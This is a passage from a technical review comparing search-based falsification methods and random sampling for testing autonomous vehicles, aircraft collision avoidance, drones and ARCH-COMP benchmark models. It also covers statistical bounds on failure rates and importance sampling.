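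Those factors leave out the simulations that the method needed to learn its distribution. That took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs for the laser-guided car and 20 rounds of 1,000 for the camera-guided one. Suppose training takes $m$ runs and then multiplies the rate of dangerous runs by $g$. Ignoring whatever turns up during training, $n$ further runs beat plain sampling only if

$$g\,n > m + n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{m}{g-1}.$$

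| Car | Training runs | Factor | Further runs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided, rarest events | 500,000 | 10 | about 56,000 |
| Laser-guided, more common events | 500,000 | 3 | 250,000 |
| Camera-guided, best case | 20,000 | 18 | about 1,200 |

O'Kelly and colleagues drew 100,000 further runs for the laser-guided car, so by this rough count the method was worthwhile only for the rarest events. For the camera-guided car, the method has a clear advantage in the best case. The researchers also observed similar behaviour with rounds of only 100 runs, which would cut the method's training to 2,000 simulations.

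The experiment also had a different aim from falsification. O'Kelly and colleagues wanted to estimate how likely dangerous events are in normal traffic, so they kept the search close to realistic driving. For instance, they let the average of each network weight shift by at most 0.01. A falsification search could move much further from realistic driving, so it might well have found a crash sooner.

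The method at least learned a strategy that was easy to interpret. It placed the other vehicles to box in the test car and made those behind drive 20% faster. Many of the most dangerous runs were sideswipes, partly because the team measured time to collision from the car's centre, which gives side impacts lower values than front or rear ones.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) examined prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X isn't a neural network, but the testers had only a compiled program and treated it as a black box. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

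The method builds each encounter second by second with a tree search that uses upper confidence bounds to balance exploration and exploitation. At every step it picks a seed for the simulator's random number generator, which determines how the pilots fly when they have no instruction to follow. The reward is higher when the aircraft are closer together. It is also higher when the manoeuvres are more likely, because the aim is to find the most probable route to a failure.

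The search ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18 of them. It ran 1,000 simulations for each of 100 three-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 25. In some of the three-aircraft near-collisions, all three aircraft received the same instruction and so gained no vertical separation, a problem the developers already knew about.

The study gave the tree search and plain random sampling equal computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. The tree search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none at any time limit. This comparison is fairer than most because it includes the sampler's own computing time and covers many starting situations.

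In the experiment, tree search and random sampling both used the same 100 starting situations and could change only what the pilots did afterwards. This restricts random sampling, because a tester who wants any failure could draw a new starting situation each time. In a set of almost six million simulated encounters that the paper cites, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision about once in 5,700. If that rate applied to the tested prototype, 200,000 new encounters, as many simulations as the main two-aircraft experiment used, would produce about 35 near-collisions. Tree search was clearly better at finding out whether a given encounter can end in a near-collision, but the experiment doesn't show which method would find any near-collision first.

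The same method can also search for encounters in which one system fails and another doesn't. Among 2,700 encounters, it found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS. It found 39 that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X, which agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer.

### The road competitions

Since 2021, the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop (SBFT, formerly SBST) has held competitions for tools that test self-driving software. In 2023 and 2024, each tool designed roads in BeamNG.tech and tried to make a car leave its lane. The driver was either BeamNG.AI, a rule-based program that knows the whole road in advance, or Dave-2, a neural network that steers by camera. The organisers repeated each three-hour search five or six times. A test takes 30 to 40 seconds, according to *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024),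 so each search had time for about 300 tests.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports results for six tools. CRAG came first with both drivers and found an average of 43.3 failures per search with BeamNG.AI and 6.0 with Dave-2. It works systematically through combinations of road lengths and curvatures, much like a covering array, without fitting a surrogate. WOGAN, which trains a neural network to generate promising roads, averaged 22.8 failures with BeamNG.AI and 0.4 with Dave-2, and more than 45% of its roads were invalid.

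In 2024, Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, compared three tools and scored the variety of their failures from 0 to 1:

| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Variety | Failures, Dave-2 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 |

OptAngle, which optimises the angles between road segments, found four times as many BeamNG.AI failures as CRAG, but its failures were the least varied. When the neural network was driving, CRAG found the most failures and the most varied ones, and it won overall. A tool's rank on one driver therefore predicted little about its rank on the other.

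Neither competition included a random baseline, so we can't tell from the results how much any of these tools gained from feedback. Tools in the 2026 self-driving track no longer have to find new failures. The only entrant put existing tests into a good order, and the organisers compared it with random ordering (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*).

### The drone competitions

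A related competition tests PX4-Avoidance, software that uses a camera to steer a drone around obstacles. The competing tools place boxes in an area of 70 by 40 metres, and a test succeeds if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of a box. In 2025, each tool could run 100 simulations per flight mission.

The overall winner that year used no feedback from the full simulator. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the tool, which places two boxes at random within limits the developers worked out from the drone's planning algorithm. One box blocks the route at a slant, and the other stands roughly at right angles to it, so the drone has to fly an S-shaped path between them. A simplified simulator, about ten times as fast as the full one, screens the candidates and passes only the promising ones to the full simulator.

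Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, recalculated the scores from the competition's files. On three missions, 24 of the pseudo-random tool's 57 scored tests succeeded. *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes an entrant that combined reinforcement learning with upper confidence bounds, and only 2 of its 17 tests succeeded. Knowledge of the planner and a lightweight simulator helped more than learning from 100 computationally intensive runs, so these results don't show that uniform sampling is the better strategy.

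Shrinah and colleagues then replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to a box. They trained it on 2,716 tests from a random generator that avoided useless arrangements. In 265 of those tests (9.8%), the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box. With the network screening candidates, the search found 375 such tests in 900 simulations (42%).

The network's advantage is again smaller once its training simulations are counted. If all 3,616 simulations had been random tests with the original success rate, about 353 would have succeeded, nearly as many as the 375. The network made up for its training simulations only around the end of the experiment, although the next mission could use it without more training. This comparison is approximate because the random tests came from a different mission. The new tool would have beaten every entrant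 under the 2025 rules, but those entrants didn't have an extra 2,716 simulations to learn from.

### Recent controlled comparisons

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare search methods under otherwise equal conditions, and those that do rarely use a detailed driving simulator. One of the more careful comparisons, *Where World Models Break* (2026), tests a world model, a neural network that predicts how an environment will develop. Each search looks through a library of 12,016 inputs for one with a failure score of at least 1.60. Within 64 tests, random search succeeded in 10.9% of searches, Bayesian optimization with a confidence bound in 40.6%, and a new method, BasinLens, in 54.7%. BasinLens's lead over random search is statistically significant, but its lead over Bayesian optimization on this measure isn't ($p = 0.061$).

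The random result implies that about 1 test in 550 reached the threshold. That rate lies between those for the balancing pole and the highway, and with only 64 tests available, feedback could help a lot. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) describes a similar effect for automated driving. With four scenario parameters, random sampling found almost no hazardous scenarios, too few to map the hazardous region, while an optimising search found enough.

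*DreamTest* (2026) compares search methods that use the same surrogate, which makes the effect of the search easier to isolate. It tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, including one that drives in the DonkeyCar simulator. One method ranks candidates by the surrogate's prediction and simulates the best. The other is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes small changes to the most promising scenarios. On DonkeyCar, ranking found 12.2 new failures per search in 4.8 distinct groups, while the genetic algorithm found 3.8 in 1.1 groups.

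The genetic algorithm found many more failures in total, 36.8, but 33.0 of these were exact repeats of known crashes. The surrogate was accurate enough that it kept directing the search to the same crash, and small changes never led the search away. With less accurate surrogates, the genetic algorithm covered more groups because the surrogates' errors occasionally moved the search somewhere new. The best search method was not always the same in the study's other environments, a parking task and a simulated humanoid.

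## What does the ARCH-COMP falsification competition show?

The falsification category of ARCH-COMP tests many tools on the same requirements every year. Its 2025 and 2026 reports also list results for uniform sampling, a baseline the road competitions lacked. However, ARCH-COMP's models are fairly simple, and none of them includes a camera.

### Models and rules

In 2026 the category had 30 requirements on eight groups of models, most of them for Simulink, MATLAB's simulation environment:

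| Model | What the search varies | Example of a requirement | Learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | throttle and brake | speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | none |
| Fuel control | throttle and a constant engine speed | fuel mixture is never off by 0.7% or more | none |
| Levitating magnet | target position | magnet settles near each new target | neural controller |
| Chasing cars | throttle and brake of the first of five cars | last two cars stay within 40 of each other | none |
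| F-16 | starting roll, pitch and yaw | plane doesn't hit the ground | none |
| Steam condenser | steam flow | pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 in the last five seconds | recurrent neural controller |
| Pacemaker | lower limit for the heart rate | 8 to 15 paced beats in ten seconds | none |
| Synthetic networks | one or two signals between 0 and 1 | output stays below 20 | the whole model |

Most of the inputs are signals, which come in two formats. In the fixed format, the organisers prescribe step-shaped signals and the spacing of the steps. In the free format, each team chooses the signals' shape and number of control points, provided the choice is "reasonable", meaning that it shouldn't draw on knowledge of the solution. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, introduced the two formats as a compromise. The fixed format makes results easier to compare,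 but for some tools it leaves only the optimisation algorithms to compare.

Each tool runs ten searches per requirement, and each search stops at its first counterexample or after 1,500 simulations. Up to 2021, each tool ran 50 searches of up to 300 simulations. The 2022 edition did not limit the number of simulations. Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report*, reintroduced a limit, set at 1,500, to compare tools more accurately on difficult requirements.

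The organisers chose many of the limits, such as the speed limit of 120, so that falsification would be possible but fairly hard. A tool that finds no violations has therefore usually missed some. In ordinary testing, however, nobody knows beforehand whether any exist.

### Who has entered

The first falsification report, in 2017, had only preliminary results. The shared collection of models dates from 2019, when four tools entered: S-TaLiRo, Breach, FalStar and falsify, which uses reinforcement learning. ARIsTEO and zlscheck joined in 2020. zlscheck needs every model rewritten in a special programming language, which lets it compute the gradient of robustness, something a black-box tool can't do. FalCAuN and ForeSee followed in 2021. In 2023, ATheNA, STGEM and NNFal (now FlexiFal) joined, while falsify and FalStar dropped out. FReaK entered in 2024 and 2025 but not in July 2026, when eight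 tools entered, two of them new (CRLFal and GLLMPro).

FalCAuN uses an approach from software verification. It allows only a few input values, such as a throttle of 0, 50 or 100 at control points two seconds apart, and mostly records only whether each output is above or below the limits in the requirement. From simulations it learns a finite-state machine that reproduces this coarse behaviour. A model checker then searches the paths through the machine for one that violates the requirement, and FalCAuN tries the corresponding input on the real model. It can reuse the same machine to check several requirements.

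In the 2026 results, FalCAuN falsified the speed limit of 120 in all ten free-format searches, and the mean and median number of simulations were both 448. Its mean and median were also equal on every other requirement it falsified. The tool apparently runs the same search each time, so its ten searches provide no more information than one.

### What replaying the inputs uncovered

Before 2021, the competition's tables contained whatever results the teams reported. In 2021, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues collected the teams' violating inputs and replayed them on reference models (*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*).

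Validation revealed errors in a shared file and in three tools' work. The file, in the shared repository, gave the maximum brake value as 350 instead of 325. Breach's team had copied a formula incorrectly. FalStar had used the wrong time bounds for one transmission requirement in earlier years, and because the validator was part of FalStar, it at first rejected other tools' correct results. FalCAuN had reported 49 violations of another transmission requirement, but replaying them confirmed none, because FalCAuN's coarse state machine turns some near misses into violations.

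ARIsTEO had the largest reversal. In 2020 it falsified the steam condenser's requirement and a nested rule on the chasing cars in all 50 searches, each time with its first simulation. In 2021 it falsified neither in any of the 50 searches. Ernst and colleagues mention changes to the tool but don't explain these two results.

The replay also allowed for numerical error, with a tolerance of 1.2 on the speed limit of 120. If a tool had reported a run with a top speed of 119.6 as a violation, the run would have counted as one even though it meets the requirement.

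### Uniform sampling beside the tools

The table shows part of the 2026 results from Khandait and colleagues in the fixed format. Each entry gives the number of successful searches out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. A dash means the team submitted no result.

| Requirement | Uniform | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
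| Transmission: speed below 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1.0) | 5 (1,131.7) |
| Transmission: engine speed below 4,750 | 10 (18.8) | 10 (22.2) | 10 (83.4) | 10 (20.7) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (13.7) |
| Transmission: stay in fourth gear after shifting | 10 (47.9) | 10 (31.4) | 10 (119.0) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (40.4) | 10 (161.0) | 10 (37.4) |
| Transmission: low engine speed keeps speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472.2) | 4 (981.8) | 9 (293.6) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) | 6 (782.2) |
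| Fuel control: mixture settles after a throttle jump | 0 | 10 (5.9) | 9 (242.2) | – | 10 (2.5) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (101.8) |
| Magnet: settle near the target | 10 (277.2) | 10 (129.2) | 10 (52.9) | – | 10 (126.6) | 10 (158.2) | 10 (75.9) |
| Cars: last gap at most 40 | 10 (16.4) | 10 (8.5) | 10 (32.5) | 10 (5.1) | 10 (38.8) | 10 (2.4) | 10 (18.0) |
| Cars: nested rule on the last gap | 0 | 0 | 1 (557.0) | 8 (43.6) | 8 (522.8) | – | 1 (1,387.3) |
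| Pacemaker: 8 to 15 beats | 6 (575.8) | 7 (783.6) | 10 (129.7) | – | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (201.0) |

The first row has the widest spread. Uniform sampling ran 15,000 simulations without exceeding the speed limit, while GLLMPro exceeded it with its first proposal in every search. The vehicle only just passes 120 at full throttle without braking, so a violating input needs every control point near an extreme of its range, which random draws almost never produce. Finding such inputs doesn't require a language model if a tool tries the extremes first. Breach starts with the corners of the parameter space, and in 2020 it falsified this requirement in all 50 free-format searches while still trying corners, with a mean and median of 11 simulations. In the fixed format it failed all 50 times. That format has more control points and therefore far more corners, and Breach tries at most 64 of them.

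Elsewhere, uniform sampling is hard to beat. In the free format, it needed 7.6 simulations on average to push the engine speed past 4,750, while ConBO-LS needed 9.7 and ATheNA 179.2. The difference between 7.6 and 9.7 could easily be chance, because the averages come from only ten searches. The number of random draws until a first hit has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so an average over ten searches has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, of the mean, which is 2.4 simulations for uniform sampling. ATheNA's average is far outside this range, and it was similarly high the year before, at 220.7. Its simulated annealing spent a long time in safe regions that a random draw jumps out of.

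On the requirement that combines a slow engine with a fast car, uniform sampling succeeded in every search, while ARIsTEO succeeded in four of its ten. ARIsTEO's six failed searches used 9,000 simulations, or 2,250 for each success. Its successful searches averaged 981.8 simulations, so it used about 3,230 per counterexample in total, almost seven times as many as uniform sampling.

Changing the input format can reverse how tools rank against uniform sampling. In the fixed format, which has three steps, every tool in the table that tried the basic magnet requirement beat uniform sampling. In the free format, uniform sampling needed 38.6 simulations on average, ForeSee 72.9, ATheNA 198.3 and ConBO-LS 366.9, while ARIsTEO succeeded in only three searches. Random signals probably did so well because the free format allows a new target every three seconds, and each change gives the magnet another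 chance to settle too slowly. For a transmission requirement about first gear, the fixed format was easier. Uniform sampling succeeded in all ten searches in that format, after 20.5 simulations on average, but only once in the free format, after 923.

The clearest success for a surrogate is in the fuel-control row. ConBO-LS found the violation after 101.8 simulations on average. The first 100 were its initial scenarios, so it usually found the violation with one of the first scenarios its surrogate chose. Uniform sampling never found it. The violation may lie at the edges of the ranges, which Bayesian optimization tends to test early.

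### FReaK's scores

FReaK had the best results of 2025. In the free format, it attempted 21 requirements and falsified each one in all ten searches. For 15 of these requirements, it needed fewer than ten simulations on average. Khandait and colleagues list no other tool that falsified the steam condenser's requirement that year.

It did less well in the fixed format. It needed 103.0 simulations to falsify the fourth-gear requirement, more than twice as many as uniform sampling, and 1,349.9 to falsify the nested rule on the last gap, compared with 176.7 in the free format. The models didn't change between the two editions, so these scores can be compared with those of 2026. CRLFal falsified the same nested rule in eight of ten searches, although its team allowed only 100 simulations per search. Counting the simulations in the two failed searches, it used about 69 per counterexample.

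FReaK still has the more consistent record, since it found at least some violations of nearly every requirement it tried. It did not take part in 2026, so that year's results on the transmission benchmark understate the state of the art.

### The F-16

The F-16 benchmark is the only one without an input signal. A scenario consists only of the plane's initial roll (36 to 51 degrees), pitch (−72 to −63) and yaw (−67.5 to −22.5), much like the starting position and orientation in the TaxiNet tests. The plane starts in a steep dive, and an automatic system has to keep it from hitting the ground for 15 seconds.

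A search over only three parameters defeated most early entrants. In the 2020 results of Ernst and colleagues, with 300 simulations per search, S-TaLiRo succeeded in 7 of 50 searches, Breach in one and uniform sampling in none. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues had one success in another 50 uniform searches, so uniform sampling found roughly one violation in 30,000 random starts across both sets. The violation isn't at any of the eight corners of the space, or Breach would have found it within eight simulations.

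By 2026, four tools falsified the requirement in all ten searches, after 45.9 to 388.5 simulations on average. Three of these averages are below the old limit of 300, so the larger budget alone doesn't explain the improvement. ConBO-LS, one of the four, needed 123.0 simulations on average. Part-X, another Bayesian method from the same team, also relies on Gaussian processes, but it found no violation in ten searches of up to 2,000 simulations. On the transmission's speed limit, however, Part-X succeeded in every search in about 30 simulations, while ConBO-LS succeeded in half of them or none, depending on the format.

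Nobody has independently confirmed the F-16 results, including FReaK's average of 1.0 simulations, because the validator doesn't support that model. ARIsTEO's withdrawn 2020 results also came from first simulations, so FReaK's result should be replayed before anyone relies on it.

### Requirements that resisted

The competing tools have, between them, falsified all but one of the 30 requirements. The exception is a requirement for SB2, one of five synthetic networks added to the competition in 2025. A program called FalBenchGen generated these networks to relieve the shortage of benchmarks. It trains recurrent networks on input and output traces that satisfy a chosen temporal-logic formula. At every moment, SB2's output must either be above 90 or fall below 50 within six seconds. The output violates this requirement if it is 90 or lower at some moment and stays at 50 or higher for the next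 six seconds.

The inputs to these networks last 24 seconds and can change only every six seconds, so a scenario consists of four numbers per signal. That search space is small compared with the transmission's, but no search has found a violation. Either SB2's violating region is tiny or it doesn't exist, and the published results can't show which.

The steam condenser is a similar case. No tool falsified it in the fixed input format in 2021, 2025 or 2026, though several have done so with freer inputs. Twenty equal steps may be unable to produce the pressure swing needed for a violation. For the nested rule on the last gap, the difficulty is clearly in the search, since CRLFal, ForeSee and FReaK all found violations, while uniform sampling and ARIsTEO found none.

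The formula for that rule also changed. Up to the 2023 report, the gap had to stay at 8 or more for 20 seconds at a time, but the 2025 report gives 5 seconds. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, older scores on the rule can't be compared with newer ones.

### What the averages hide

By the competition's rules, a mean covers successful searches only, but ConBO-LS's means evidently cover failures too. On the nested rule, it has one success and a mean of 1,387.3 simulations, though the mean of a single success would be a whole number. If the nine failures count as 1,500 simulations each, the success came after $13{,}873 - 13{,}500 = 373$. The mean for the speed limit of 120 has the same problem, because five whole numbers can't average 1,131.7. Counting the five failures at 1,500 each leaves an average of 763 for the successes. Comparing the printed mean with ForeSee's 472.6 therefore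 makes ConBO-LS look slower than it was.

On 11 of ConBO-LS's 24 fixed-format requirements, the median is below 100 simulations, so at least half of the searches for each ended before the surrogate was used to choose any simulations. The 9.7 simulations for engine speed are in effect another measurement of sampling without feedback. ConBO-LS's shared budget puts it at a disadvantage on hard requirements. Its 2026 figures repeat those of 2025.

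Some other entries look doubtful. ARIsTEO has the same success count, mean and median for one transmission requirement as for a combined requirement that includes it. The combined requirement also includes one that ARIsTEO falsified in all ten searches, so the combined score of six out of ten is probably a copying error. FlexiFal's 2025 averages on three synthetic networks were 4,000, 4,250 and 7,000 simulations, although the competition's limit was 1,500.

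The random baseline also has gaps. According to Khandait and colleagues, nobody ran it in the free format on the F-16, the steam condenser or two of the magnet requirements. The comparison with LLM-Falsifier lists zero successes for uniform sampling on the steam condenser and those two magnet requirements. These zeros apparently stand for missing data, since the other baseline figures in the comparison match the competition's. Uniform sampling succeeded in eight of ten fixed-format searches on one of the two magnet requirements, the one with three conditions on position.

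Teams also adapt their tools to the benchmarks, which have barely changed in years. FalStar's team limited its signals to two to four control points, and according to the 2019 report, it was clear beforehand that this would be enough for the transmission benchmark. Each falsification team still runs its tool on its own machine. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, describe a system used in other parts of ARCH-COMP that runs submitted tools on the same hardware, and they hope to extend automated evaluation to all categories.

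Khandait and colleagues name no winner, saying that every tool has strengths and weaknesses and that several teams attempted only some of the requirements. The data support this decision, since no entrant leads on every row and a ranking by average score would depend heavily on how many transmission requirements it included.

### Do these models stand in for a camera-driven car?

The competition's budget of 1,500 simulations is enough to set it apart from tests in a detailed driving simulator. At a minute per run, a search that uses the full budget takes 25 hours, and ten such searches take more than ten days. With a budget of 180 simulations, a uniform search for the slow-engine, fast-car violation would succeed about 32% of the time instead of nearly always. CRLFal's average of 53.3 simulations would still be well within that budget. Results that took close to 1,500 simulations are of little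 use to a tester with a slow simulator.

The failures also lie in different parts of the search space. Several of the competition's violations need extreme inputs, such as full throttle or a sudden jump, and tools that try extremes first do well on them. TaxiNet failed when a shadow fell across the runway in the early afternoon, and VerifAI's test car failed when another car was orange. Neither the time of day nor the colour was at the end of its range, so testing only extreme values would have missed both failures.

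None of the models has categorical parameters, rejected scenes or randomness hidden from the sampler, all of which are common in Scenic programs. The learned components don't make the models more similar to these programs, because they take a few numbers as input instead of a camera image.

The F-16 benchmark is the closest to a driving scenario, because its search varies a few starting conditions and failures are rare. The competition gives evidence that feedback helps there, as it did in the highway and aircraft experiments, and that uniform sampling is enough when failures are common, as it was for TaxiNet. The ranking of tools on the transmission benchmark is unlikely to carry over to driving scenarios. The organisers plan to accept models written in Python, which could let them include simulators with a Python interface, such as CARLA, if runs were short enough for ten searches per requirement.

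## What can be concluded from the violations found, or from finding none?

A search that finds no counterexample still limits how common failures can be, provided its scenarios were independent draws from a fixed distribution. If a share $p$ of all draws would fail, $n$ draws all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

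$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 1,500 simulations the bound is 0.2%, and for 180 it is 1.7%. If the search finds $k$ failures, the bound is the largest $p$ for which the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is at least 5%. One failure in 1,500 simulations raises the bound to 0.32%.

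The 95% describes the method rather than the system. If the true share of violations were above 0.2%, fewer than one search in 20 would find none.

A bound of 0.2% is also weak for a car, because one failure in 500 runs of 30 seconds each is about one every four hours. The laser-guided highway car that O'Kelly and colleagues tested had about one dangerous run in 81,000, so a test of 1,500 random runs would find no dangerous runs 98% of the time.

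### Failure rates depend on the chosen distribution

In the competition, none of 15,000 uniformly sampled fixed-format runs exceeded the transmission's speed limit of 120. That bounds the failure probability at 0.02%, but only for inputs sampled this way. A driver joining a motorway may well hold full throttle for 20 seconds, which exceeds the limit every time.

The parameter ranges also affect $p$. If a tester doubles the range of one parameter and the added half is safe, $p$ halves although the system hasn't changed. A bound applies to real traffic only if the sampling distribution resembles real traffic, and it doesn't cover conditions that the tester left out.

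### Why the formula fails for other samplers

An active sampler chooses scenarios based on earlier results, so its misses aren't independent. One bad start can put every later simulation in the same safe region. In the tests by Lidén Eddeland and colleagues, 64% of the CMA-ES searches on the first-gear requirement found no violation within 300 simulations. For each of those searches, the formula would give an upper bound of 1% on the share of scenarios that violate the requirement, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. But uniform sampling needed only about 20 simulations per violation, so the true share was around 5%, and the bound would have been wrong for all of those searches.

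The bound does hold for VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler, because an unsuccessful search has drawn every scenario from the starting distribution.

Plain Halton points are deterministic, so whether any of the first $n$ points lies in the violating region is already fixed, and there is no 5% risk to calculate. Viswanadha and colleagues nevertheless computed 95% confidence intervals for their Halton runs, treating them as an approximation of random sampling. This is probably conservative with few parameters, since even spacing leaves smaller gaps, but with many parameters it can understate the failure rate. For example, none of the first 16 points combines a value from the lower half of the seventh parameter's range with one from the upper half of the eighth's. If a system fails only in that quarter of the space, all 16 runs pass, and the formula gives an upper bound of 17% when the true failure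 rate is 25%.

### Recovering a probability from biased samples

Cross-entropy sampling produces too many failures on purpose, but a tester can correct for this because the sampler's distribution is known. Let $f$ be the distribution of interest and $g$ the one the sampler used. Each failure counts with an importance weight $w = f/g$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(\theta_i)}{g(\theta_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\rho(\theta_i)<0].$$

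On average this gives the right answer, because $g$ cancels:

$$\int \frac{f(\theta)}{g(\theta)}\,\mathbf{1}[\rho(\theta)<0]\;g(\theta)\,d\theta = \int \mathbf{1}[\rho(\theta)<0]\,f(\theta)\,d\theta = p.$$

The earlier system fails when three parameters each lie in one particular bucket. After four counterexamples, the sampler gives each critical bucket a probability of 0.475 instead of 0.2, so 10.7% of runs fail. If the tester stops updating the distribution at that point, each failure has a weight of $(0.2/0.475)^3 \approx 0.075$, and 10.7% times 0.075 is 0.8%, the failure probability under the original distribution.

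The weights become very large where failures are possible but $g$ is tiny. In the earlier case, a second violating region of the same size makes $p$ 1.6%. After 20 counterexamples, all in the first region, only about one run in 70,000 reaches the second, and a failure there has a weight of 556. A batch of 1,000 further runs will usually miss the second region and give an estimate near 0.8%, half the true value. About one batch in 70 will hit it and give an estimate above 50%. The estimates average to the correct value over many batches, even though each one is wrong. If $g$ is exactly zero in part of the violating region, the average is also too low.

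Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a defensive mixture to prevent this. A share $\alpha$ of the draws comes from the learned distribution and the rest from $f$, so no weight can exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the largest weight is 2, and 1,000 runs would hit the second region about four times. Weighted failures no longer follow a binomial distribution, so they derive a new upper bound that holds with probability $1-\beta$:

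$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7 \ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W,$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results.

When a search finds no failures, the first two terms are zero. For 1,500 runs, $\alpha = 0.5$ and 95% confidence, the third term is 1.1%, nearly six times the bound from uniform sampling. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound in this case. Each draw from the mixture fails with probability at least $p/2$, so solving $(1-p/2)^{1500} = 0.05$ gives an upper bound on $p$ of 0.4%, which is still twice the bound from uniform sampling.

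Weighting tightens the bound when failures occur. Dietrich and colleagues tested the weighted bound on a car that must brake behind another, where about 0.85% of starting conditions led to a collision. The gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly like $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for uniform sampling. On a simulated quadrotor with a true value of about 1.37%, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38% with weights and 1.43% without. At a minute per simulation, those runs would take almost two years.

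Weights are harder to control when a scenario has a long series of random disturbances, because the weight of a run is a product with one factor per disturbance. If each of 100 disturbances is 10% less likely under $g$ than under $f$, the weight is about 38,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets the distribution of each disturbance depend on the system's current state. On four systems, its estimates were more accurate than those from plain random sampling and earlier importance sampling.

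Another way to save simulations is to estimate the failure probability on a surrogate. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a Gaussian process to pass/fail results. The method alternates between simulating realistic scenarios whose outcome is uncertain, scenarios on the predicted border of the violating region, and scenarios inside it. It then applies importance sampling to the surrogate, which takes almost no compute to evaluate. Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that detects runways, varying the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and report needing orders of magnitude fewer simulations than existing methods. However, errors in the surrogate carry over to the estimate. In the earlier example of the overlooked cones, the estimated failure probability would be practically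 zero.

### How Part-X estimates the violating volume

Part-X was built for the question of what an unsuccessful search means. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe an algorithm that divides the parameter space into boxes:

1. Simulate some scenarios in each undecided box, fit a Gaussian process to that box alone, and add more scenarios by expected improvement.
2. Compute an upper and a lower limit for robustness at many random points in the box. If the lower limit is above zero everywhere, label the box satisfying. If the upper limit is below zero everywhere, label it violating.
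3. Cut every box that is still undecided into equal parts along a random dimension, and repeat.

The algorithm keeps running some simulations in boxes it has already labelled, and withdraws a label if new results contradict it. At the end, it calculates the violating volume as the share of the space where a chosen quantile of the predicted robustness is below zero. The error guarantees assume, among other things, that the Gaussian processes have the right length scales.

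The team tested Part-X on the F-16 at different starting altitudes, in 50 searches of up to 5,000 simulations each. At 2,300 feet, the estimated volume was 0.0687%, close to the 0.0679% from 250,000 uniform samples. At 2,338.5 feet, no search found a crash, but the estimate was still about three in a million, with an interval from zero to nine in a million. Pedrielli and colleagues treat an interval that includes zero as inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether to continue. The plane was probably safe at that altitude, since its worst run cleared the ground by 0.06 feet, though the worst run from 2,338.4 feet went 0.04 feet below ground.

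### Checking Part-X's competition intervals

Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 competition that gave such intervals, and Khandait and colleagues print them without analysing them in depth. The uniform baseline allows a check, since the violating volume is the same thing as the probability that a uniform draw fails. Ten uniform searches that took 74.1 simulations on average, for example, amount to 10 failures in 741 draws. The table covers some fixed-format requirements that Part-X falsified in all ten searches:

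| Requirement | Part-X's 95% interval | Share of uniform draws that failed | 95% interval from those draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed below 120 | 0 to 0.06% | 0 of 15,000 | below 0.02% |
| Transmission: stay in fourth gear after shifting | 0 to 7.7% | 2.1% | 1.0 to 3.6% |
| Transmission: stay in second gear after shifting | 0 to 0 | 1.3% | 0.6 to 2.3% |
| Five cars: all gaps stay above 7.5 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% | 0.03 to 0.16% |
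| Transmission: engine speed below 4,750 | 11.6 to 27.7% | 5.3% | 2.6 to 9.1% |
| Transmission: low engine speed keeps speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 3.4 to 19.7% | 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.4% |

Only the first two intervals agree with the baseline. The next two are too low and the last two too high.

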